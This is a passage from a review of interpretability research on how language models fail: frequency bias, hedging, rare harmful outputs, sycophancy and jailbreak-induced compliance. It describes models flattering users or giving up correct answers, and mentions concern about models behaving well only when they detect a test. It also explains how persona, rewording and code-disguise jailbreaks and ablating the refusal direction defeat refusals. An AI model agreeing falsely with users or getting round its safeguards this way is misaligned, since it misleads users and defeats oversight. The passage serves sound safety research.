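Here $P_{\mathrm{freq}}$ is the token's overall frequency, $L$ is the support it gets from the context, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model relies on frequency. If the context supports two tokens equally and one is 100 times as common as the other, the odds in favor of the more common one are 100 to 1 when $\lambda$ is 1, 10 to 1 when it is 0.5, and 1 to 1 when it is 0. In ordinary text, $\lambda$ falls as the model reads more of a passage. It stays high if the researchers shuffle the tokens, and jumps back up if they switch to another passage halfway through.

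Changing $\lambda$, unlike changing an entropy neuron, can change the answer. In one arithmetic problem, Llama-3.2-3B wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then divided some cookies among four people, leaving out the host. The word "invited", which leads to counting the host, had a probability of 16% but ranked below the much more common comma. When Liu and colleagues multiplied $\lambda$ by 0.65, "invited" ranked first and the model reached the right answer. Over 1,536 problems, this setting removed 14.3% of the model's errors, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. A general preference for common words apparently caused some of the wrong answers, and a circuit for arithmetic would not include that preference.

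The evidence from other models is weaker. All nine models tested improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant. The best of several settings will often beat the original by chance.

### Hedging in words

A phrase such as "I'm not sure" is part of the output, and it may not match how the model divides probability among answers. A model might give the same answer every time but always express doubt about it, or give five different answers when asked the same question five times and state each one as fact.

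Researchers can measure uncertainty about the answer itself by sampling several replies to one question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth". The entropy across the groups is called semantic entropy. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the doubt expressed in the wording, as rated by another model. The correlation averaged only 0.28 to 0.34 across three sets of factual questions for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B.

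Some of this mismatch comes from how semantic entropy is defined. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, all its replies mean the same thing, so its semantic entropy is zero even though the wording expresses complete doubt. This may help explain why the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.05 on the set where it refused 43% of the questions. It does not explain the many confidently worded wrong answers that changed from one sample to the next.

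Ji and colleagues also found a single direction in the residual stream that controls how hesitant the wording is. They averaged the model's activity on questions it answered with doubt and subtracted the average for questions it answered with certainty. Adding this vector made replies more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A vector computed from one set of questions also worked on the other sets.

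They then added the vector where the wording expressed less doubt than the semantic entropy warranted. Confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32.4% of replies to 22.3%. About two thirds of that drop came from refusals and the rest from wrong answers that now included a hedge. Correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%. A random vector of the same size did almost as well on one of the three sets but much worse on the other two, so the vector's direction accounts for only part of the improvement.

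A model can also state its confidence as a number or a category, and this rating, too, reflects more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the model's activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

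That line break comes before the request for a rating, so the model computes something like a rating without being asked for one. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Changing the activity at the position that produces the first token of the answer did not change the rating. The ratings are still informative, because given one right and one wrong answer, the right one gets the higher rating about 71% of the time, compared with 75% for token probabilities.

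Current leading models still hedge unreliably. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score that compares how decisive each claim sounds with how consistently the model makes it over repeated samples. A perfect match scores 1, and these models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a model on its own answers, with hedges added to match how consistently it gives them. The aim is to change the hedges without changing the answers' probabilities. To the extent that this works, explaining why a model sounds unsure doesn't explain how it divides probability among answers, or vice versa.

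### Failures too rare to sample

The smallest probabilities in the distribution are the hardest to test. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent samples, it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this equals 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The extended IOI circuit had a test set of 26,000 prompts. Even if a test of that size produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 8,700. At that rate, a service answering a billion similar requests a day would fail on about 115,000 of them.

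The bound also depends on how the software picks tokens. Many safety tests record one reply per prompt, often by always picking the most probable token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared this method with repeated random sampling on 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests with the first method, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them in 10,000 random samples per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

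An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and with this many samples even rare false alarms matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that this judge raises false alarms less often than that, unless Olmo's replies are easier to judge.

A circuit could leave out whatever produces such replies and still score well. Suppose a model gives a harmful first token a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the circuit gives it 1 in 100 million but keeps the other tokens in the same proportions. The KL divergence is about 0.0008 nats, less than half the 0.002 nats between the model and the circuit on the right answers in the earlier 100-prompt example.

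Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of a harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

Jones and colleagues address that problem by forecasting the worst prompt in a large collection from the worst prompts in a small one. If $p$ is the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour, they assume that for the most dangerous prompts, $-\ln p$ falls as a power of the size of the collection. Suppose $-\ln p$ is 8 for the worst prompt in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000, so it halves with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 0.03%,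 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual prompts can distort it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. They also varied a model's system prompt, the instructions that set it up for a particular job, and forecast the highest probability of a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when the misaligned answer has stayed below 50% throughout the small test, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

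The larger collections were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, and their prompts came from the same source. The forecasts do not cover users who write different kinds of prompts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs so rare that a test may contain no prompt that comes close to producing them. They drew random inputs from a known distribution and estimated how often a small model's top token would be a particular target. They chose targets with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured using about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

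Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, in which the target is more common, and corrects for the change. Each input $x$ that produces the target counts as $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its original probability. Suppose the target appears if and only if the input contains a word found in one in a million inputs. If a researcher uses that word in half of the samples, each of those samples counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million. The other half count as zero, so the average is the correct probability, 1 in a million.

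This works only if the search finds inputs that produce the target, so Wu and Hilton also tried a method that uses the model's internal activity and needs no such inputs. They recorded the model's final vector for $n$ ordinary inputs and split each vector into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial vectors (about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs) and calculated the share that would produce the target. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

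In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling gave better estimates than methods based on the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. They remain interested in the internal methods because some inputs that trigger rare outputs may be practically impossible to find. For example, they are concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The models they tested had only one to four layers, and each output was a single token, while a serious failure would usually take many.

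Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the independence assumption with a gradual search through vectors of the model's internal activity. Their method keeps the vectors closest to producing the target, makes small random changes to them, and repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. A 1-in-a-million event might become six steps that each have a 1-in-10 chance, and multiplying the chances gives the estimate. The search relies on a model of which vectors are typical, so errors in that model affect the estimate.

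The comparison between the new method and the recombination method used networks of the same small sizes. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was better in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer one. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, so it could do better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor looking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, despite the extra false alarms.

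## Why a model that can answer correctly agrees with a user's mistake

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It is a useful test of what explanations of success leave out, because a researcher can ask a model the same question twice, once on its own and once with a wrong answer suggested by the user. If the model is right the first time and wrong the second, it had the information it needed, and the user's suggestion changed its answer. The researcher can then look for the parts of the model that respond to the suggestion.

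### A change of preference in the later layers

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to seven open models, most with about 7 billion parameters. They added a user opinion to the questions, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option on 63.7% of questions, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the models gave up a correct answer.

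Wang, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the answer changes. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, runs with and without a user's opinion look alike for the first ten layers. They separate at around layers 16 to 19, where the model starts to favor the correct option if there is no opinion and the user's option if there is one. When there is an opinion, the correct option never gets a strong lead. The researchers conclude that the opinion stops a preference for the correct answer from forming.

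They also copied internal activity between runs with and without the user's opinion. Activity from a run without the opinion reduced agreement with the user, and activity from a run with the opinion increased it. But in Llama they copied activity at layer 32, the last layer, where the internal state almost determines the output, so the experiment gives little evidence about where the opinion first has an effect.

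### Separating the opinion from the answer

The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of an output. If an earlier layer recorded that the user prefers option B without yet raising the logit of B, the lens would miss it. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal by comparing three versions of each question.

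In the paper's example, the correct answer is helium, option D. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers D when given the plain question. In the second version, the user says they believe the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model answers B. The third version contains no opinion but swaps the labels on helium and hydrogen. The model answers B again, which is now correct.

The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only one of them contains an opinion. Parts of the model that matter for both changes are probably involved in choosing an answer. Parts that matter only when the opinion is present are probably involved in handling it.

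The researchers started with 2,476 questions in science, medicine and engineering. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still found the right answer when the labels or the texts of the options were swapped, and gave a wrong answer when the user suggested one. The first two requirements make it unlikely that the model was guessing or had memorised a letter. Among the questions that met both, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions flipped Llama's answer in 32.8% of cases. This is below the range that Wang, Li and colleagues found, perhaps because the model answers these questions reliably.

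Chen and colleagues then patched activity from the plain run into each of the altered runs and measured how much of the original answer came back:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer. If $\Delta$ is +4 in the plain run and −2 in the altered run, and patching raises the −2 to +1, then $R$ is 3/6, or 0.5. An $R$ of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's $\Delta$.

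In the label-swapped run, patching the residual stream at the final token had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on. In the opinion run, the effect began at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final token about five layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Patching individual attention heads showed the same division. After layer 16, the heads that mattered most in the opinion run also tended to matter most in the label-swapped run (correlation 0.85). These late heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and a few of them, the "opinion heads", had a large effect only when there was an opinion. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from these heads but could not reliably read the correct one.

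Patching only the four strongest opinion heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. It started at 100% because the researchers selected questions where the model followed the user's opinion. Setting a single head to zero raised accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6. The signal was spread across more heads in the other two models, but patching ten heads still reduced sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

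The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied a late head's output from one question into an unrelated one, the first question's answer became much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. This would be expected if the output meant something like "the option the user named", which would not refer to the first answer in a prompt where the user named something else.

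Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar division of labour when a persuasive passage argued for a wrong option. In models from four families, a few heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and earlier heads redirect that attention in response to key words in the passage. For the main copying head in a Llama 3 model, restoring only the attention pattern from a run without the passage raised the correct option's probability by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 points when the head's whole output was restored. Most of this head's error therefore came from where it attended, and its copying still worked.

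### When the user only expresses doubt

Chen and colleagues tested whether the same early heads matter when the user expresses disagreement in other ways:

| Form of disagreement | Correlation with effects in the original format | Shared among the ten strongest heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer named, no answer options given | 0.85 | 8 |
| Wrong answer proposed after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
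| Wrong answer described but not named | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" with no alternative | 0.27 | 4 |

In the third format, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads can't just be copying a letter or a word. When the user expresses doubt without suggesting an answer, largely different heads are responsible. Several of these heads carry the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they suppress it, much as the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit. The evidence for suppression is indirect, because a probe can show that a head carries the answer but not what the head does with it.

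Earlier studies examined this kind of doubt. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) identified 64 heads that strongly influence sycophantic replies and studied how much they attend to the user's challenge. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found a small group of heads in the middle layers that attend strongly to the user's doubt. When the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", Gemma-3-4B changed 40.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 51.7%. Shifting the activity of selected heads away from the sycophantic pattern lowered these figures to 34.4% and 25.0%.

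Probes could also easily detect sycophancy elsewhere in the model, but what they detected was less useful for changing the behaviour. Probes on Gemma's feedforward blocks were up to 97.3% accurate, but steering the model along their directions lowered the accuracy of its second answers from 42.6% to 39.6%.

An explanation of sycophancy based only on stated opinions would thus miss much of what happens when a user says "Are you sure?". The effect of such doubt varies by model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, doubt alone changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's reliable answers, 10.7% of Mistral-7B's and only 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's. That left only 12 usable examples for Gemma, so they did not analyse its heads in this condition.

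### Heads that respond to the error

The opinion heads push a model toward the user's answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads that often push the model away from it. He compared prompts such as "I believe the answer is Sydney. Am I correct?" with matching prompts in which the user's answer was right. Separately, he compared true and false statements that no user had endorsed. For each comparison, he ranked heads by how much their output changed.

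In the twelve open models Pandey tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of the top 15, and the effects of individual connections correlated at 0.993 between the two tasks. He concludes that the heads carry a signal meaning "this is wrong", whether or not a user is applying pressure.

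Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the share of wrong opinions the model agreed with from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements moved only from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help this model resist a mistaken user but are not needed to judge a statement on its own.

This result complicates the claim about a shared signal. If the model uses these heads to detect that a statement is false, removing them should make it worse at judging statements. Perhaps other heads can do the same job when there is no user to contradict. The heads may also respond to falsehood in isolated statements without the model using that response.

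Results from other models are less consistent. In Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with every wrong opinion, removing the shared heads *lowered* agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same result if half the statements were true. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their average activity had no clear effect on agreement. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the total and others may perform the same function.

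Even in Gemma-2-2B, the shared heads can help produce agreement as well as reduce it, depending on what the rest of the model is doing. When Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored just two of the shared ones, sycophancy returned to at least its normal rate.

### Two comparisons and two groups of heads

Removing heads reduces sycophancy in one study and increases it in another. Both results can be right because the researchers chose the heads by different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, so they found heads that respond to the presence of an opinion. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones. Both cases contain an opinion, so he found heads that respond to whether it is wrong. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction, writing that Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion".

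Together, the findings suggest that the reply depends on the balance between two groups of heads. One carries information to later layers about which answer the user prefers, and the other signals that the user is mistaken. This would explain why removing the first group makes a model more accurate under pressure and removing the second makes it more likely to agree with the user. But neither study tested both groups in the same model on the same prompts, so this explanation is only a reasonable inference.

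Researchers also disagree about whether a sycophantic model has registered the user's error. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a preference for the correct answer never fully forms, while Pandey holds that the model detects the error and agrees anyway. They may differ partly because they gave the model different tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues had it choose among four options, which required retrieving the correct answer, whereas Pandey only had it say whether the user was correct. A model could contain a signal that "Sydney" is wrong as the capital of Australia without having retrieved "Canberra".

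Pandey's evidence that models notice the user's mistake is also weaker than the title of his paper suggests. The error signal is an average over many prompts, and Gemma-2-2B resisted the user on most of them, so the signal could be strong when the model resists and weak when it gives in. To address this, he used the logit lens to compare the two groups of prompts. In two smaller models, the groups differed most in the middle or later layers and less at the end. He reads this as the model favouring the correct answer before a later override. But a large difference between the groups does not show that the models favoured the correct answer at any layer on the prompts where they gave in. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference grew until the last layer, with no sign of a late override.

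Pandey also disagrees with Genadi and colleagues about how sycophancy relates to truthfulness. Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between the directions for the two, which Pandey attributes to differences in prompt format. A simpler explanation may be that Genadi and colleagues studied users who expressed doubt without naming an answer, which the table above shows involves different heads from a stated opinion.

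### Less sycophancy with the same heads

A model can become much less sycophantic while the heads associated with the behaviour barely change. Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which he describes as having the same base weights but newer post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The newer model agreed with wrong opinions 3.5% of the time, down from 39%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

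He then removed from each model's residual stream the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. This raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. He takes the larger effect as a sign that training had masked the mechanism without removing it. However, the newer model's agreement rate had more room to rise. Even after the intervention, the newer model would agree only about 30% of the time, less often than the older model did without the intervention, so post-training seems to have changed something besides the influence of this direction.

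He also trained two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies that favoured correcting a mistaken user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. To see whether the error signal had changed, he trained a probe on prompts with right and wrong opinions and tested it on isolated true and false statements. Its score changed by at most 0.026, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled changed it by at most 0.002.

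A model that corrects its users still has to detect their errors, so the persistence of an error signal is not a bad sign in itself. Training may have succeeded by teaching the model to use the signal better. Pandey raises the possibility that some prompts could restore the old route to agreement and bring sycophancy back, but he did not show that any such prompts exist. The shared heads also persist when training makes the behaviour worse. In Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, sycophancy was 3.6 times as high as in the original, but the correlation between the two head rankings was almost the same (0.848 compared with 0.846). So the presence of these heads is weak evidence of how sycophantic a model is.

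The opinion heads might be more revealing. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training and found that the effect of the late, answer-retrieving heads after training was, on average, 1.01 times their effect in the base model. For the early heads the figure was 1.33, and the ten strongest in the trained model had more than doubled in effect. The doubling is somewhat exaggerated, since choosing the strongest heads after training favours those that happened to grow. Still, post-training appears to have increased the influence of the user's opinion while leaving the retrieval of answers almost unchanged. A more informative test would measure the opinion heads before and after training *against* sycophancy, which none of these experiments did.

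### Several behaviours under one name

A complete account of how users' opinions change a model's factual answers would not cover all sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, 2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise such as "You are brilliant". They found a direction in the residual stream for each behaviour, using the same kind of difference between averages that Ji and colleagues used for hesitant wording.

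In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one are nearly identical in early layers. Their cosine similarity there is about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25, the similarity has fallen to about 0.07. The model therefore seems to represent agreement first, and only later whether the claim is true. Praise has a separate direction at every layer.

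The researchers also added each direction to the residual stream to test whether it could change one behaviour at a time. On average across layers, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the others by no more than about 1. However, these results don't establish that the behaviours have separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism for agreement could have produced them. The model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so strengthening such a mechanism could only add agreement with false claims, and weakening it could only remove agreement with true ones.

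A harder set of questions avoids most of this problem, because the model endorsed false claims in 49.8% of its replies to them before any intervention. Steering toward sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. For steering toward agreement with true claims, the ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement are therefore partly separable, though less so than the first test suggests.

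Models can also represent sycophancy about facts differently from sycophancy about opinions, though this depends on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied replies to users who insisted on a false claim or a strongly held opinion. A model is sycophantic about an opinion when it abandons its neutral position and adopts the user's view. A probe trained on factual sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B scored 0.98 on new factual examples and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.91 and 0.61, so the probe transferred poorly to opinions. The directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

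In Llama, steering with two separate directions reduced both kinds of sycophancy more than steering with one combined direction. The combined direction could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unusable, while separate directions reduced it to 7%. Factual sycophancy fell to 11% with the combined direction and 9% with separate ones. Baez and colleagues caution that their factual and opinion examples may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which would make the two behaviours look more distinct than they are.

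Some forms of sycophancy may not have their own small set of attention heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested 96 heads on three forms and found 26 that mattered more for one of them, but none specific to either of the other two. The ten most important heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of their full layers.

### Useful corrections depend on some of the same weights

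Removing opinion heads does little harm to accuracy on plain questions, which is part of the case for removing them. But plain questions contain no claims from anyone else, so accuracy on them doesn't measure whether a model has become worse at accepting a good correction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer when the prompt supplies new information.

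They gave four recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the same wrong answer attributed to different sources. The models followed a credible outside source more often than the user, and they followed a source more often if the prompt said it had usually been right before. By contrast, a user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference to the smaller models that Wang, Li and colleagues tested. But the two tests are not equivalent, because a user who claims expertise is different from a textbook or a lookup tool.

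Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers also made little difference. If the models were agreeing mainly to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user could not see their answers.

The less sycophantic models were also less likely to follow credible sources. On questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions to resist the user also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues removed a very small set of weights that support sycophancy from open models. This left general abilities largely unaffected but made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

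Chen and colleagues did not test whether removing the opinion heads makes a model ignore users who are right. If it does, these heads help the model succeed when a user supplies a correct answer that the model would not have found itself.

### What plain correct answers can reveal

A researcher who studied only plain questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly could have found the late heads that retrieve the answer. That would also explain much of the sycophantic reply, since largely the same heads deliver the user's wrong answer. If the study also showed that these heads copy whatever they attend to, as Sun and colleagues found for the heads they studied, it would show where the model is vulnerable.

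The same researcher would have no reason to include the opinion heads, which carry neither answer when the user gives no opinion, and would leave out the heads that respond to doubt for the same reason. The error-signal heads in Gemma-2-2B would look unimportant, because removing them hardly affects the model's judgements of isolated statements. The researcher would also see no relevant change after post-training, because the retrieval heads stayed the same and the opinion heads, which grew stronger, had been left out.

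In this case, a separate mechanism overrides the usual one, mainly by redirecting it rather than outweighing it. The retrieval heads still work normally but retrieve the wrong information, so an accurate explanation of how they work may not predict when the model will agree with a mistake.

Researchers could also find some of the missing heads by studying correct replies, since some should be active when a user states the correct answer or when a model resists a wrong one. A study of plain questions leaves out the user's opinion, which a researcher could add while still studying only correct replies. However, the researcher would first have to suspect that opinions matter, as all of these researchers did.

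The evidence about particular heads comes entirely from open models, mostly small ones, answering short factual questions. The results on the error signal come mainly from one author, and at 70 billion parameters the shared heads he found were no longer clearly necessary. In long conversations, where a user's views and the model's flattery can build up, the model's agreement may depend on parts of the model that none of these experiments examined.

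## Why a model that recognises a harmful request sometimes answers it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can get a model to answer the same request by presenting it differently. Researchers can therefore compare a success (the refusal) with a failure (the answer) on one request, as they did with sycophancy.

Most explanations start from successful refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that one direction in the residual stream largely governs refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse even harmless ones. This suggests that a jailbreak works by keeping the signal along this direction too weak to trigger a refusal. That seems true of many jailbreaks, but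 it doesn't explain what weakens the signal, and in at least one family of jailbreaks the signal is still active when the model complies.

### Recognising harm and refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Since models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the comparison can't show whether the direction represents harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, all without jailbreaks.

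Researchers examined the model's activity at the last token of the request and at the last token of the full prompt, which includes the fixed tokens that chat software adds after every request. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request tended to resemble its activity on other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, it looked more like the activity on requests the model normally answers. The model had represented the request as harmful but still did not refuse it.

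Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

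The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, but the one for the refusal direction is ambiguous. "No" also expresses refusal, so the refusal direction might produce it regardless of the model's judgement. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words rather than a "true refusal".

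The harmfulness signal can still help detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On prompts that had persuaded the model Qwen2 to comply, a classifier based on this signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe text.

### Different ways for refusal to fail

If a model has to recognise harm and then turn that recognition into a refusal, it can fail at either stage. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for successful jailbreaks from three families. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each family left a different pattern:

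| Family of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Rewording attacks are the hardest to reconcile with a single refusal direction, because the model complies even though the refusal signal is active. Chua and colleagues list among their contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but this doesn't fit rewording attacks. Something later in the model may outweigh the signal, or the signal may not determine the reply on these prompts. Chua and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

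They interpret the signals' return during the answer as the model recognising the harm too late to change what it does. But by then the harmful text is part of the model's own input, so a direction that responds to such text would be active anyway. They also measured each family at the token where its signals peaked, which shows that the signals appear at some point but not that they last.

The HARC training method teaches a model to activate the two directions together. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of a rewording attack from 47% to 6%, but it cut that of an attack that disguises requests using code only from 35% to 29%. This fits the measurements, because the model barely recognises harm in the disguised requests, so the training has little to connect to refusal. However, ordinary training on the same examples cut the rewording attack's success rate further, to 4.7%, so the large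 drop is not evidence for the explanation. HARC's clearer benefit is that the model refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), a more controlled study that looked only at roleplay, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. It measured how much of the difference in the model's internal state between the two requests remained when the same roleplay surrounded both. The difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the tokens that introduce the reply. Where the study could compare the two outcomes, the difference was weaker for requests that the model answered under roleplay than for those it still refused. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusal, so those changes helped cause the model to answer.

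The effect of each part of the roleplay depended on the other parts. A part that had little effect by itself could have a large effect when combined with others, so a researcher who tested each part separately could miss it.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that, in two models of about 7 billion parameters, attention heads that promote refusal compete with others that promote continuing the text. Sycophancy involves a similar competition between heads that push for agreement and heads that push against it.

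Refusal can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the questions in that format, even those it usually refused when they were open-ended. Its activity was also about a third as aligned with the refusal direction as it was on the open-ended versions.

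They then switched off the ten attention heads that most strongly promote answer letters. On questions the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. If the lost probability had spread over the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, the refusal token would have reached only about 1.2%. The letter heads therefore seem to suppress refusal, but even with them switched off, most of the refusal that the open-ended question produces is still missing. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

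An explanation of how a model refuses harmful requests identifies steps that can fail, such as recognising harm or passing that recognition on to the reply. It doesn't cover the personas, code or answer formats that interfere with those steps, because the plain requests a model refuses don't contain them.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

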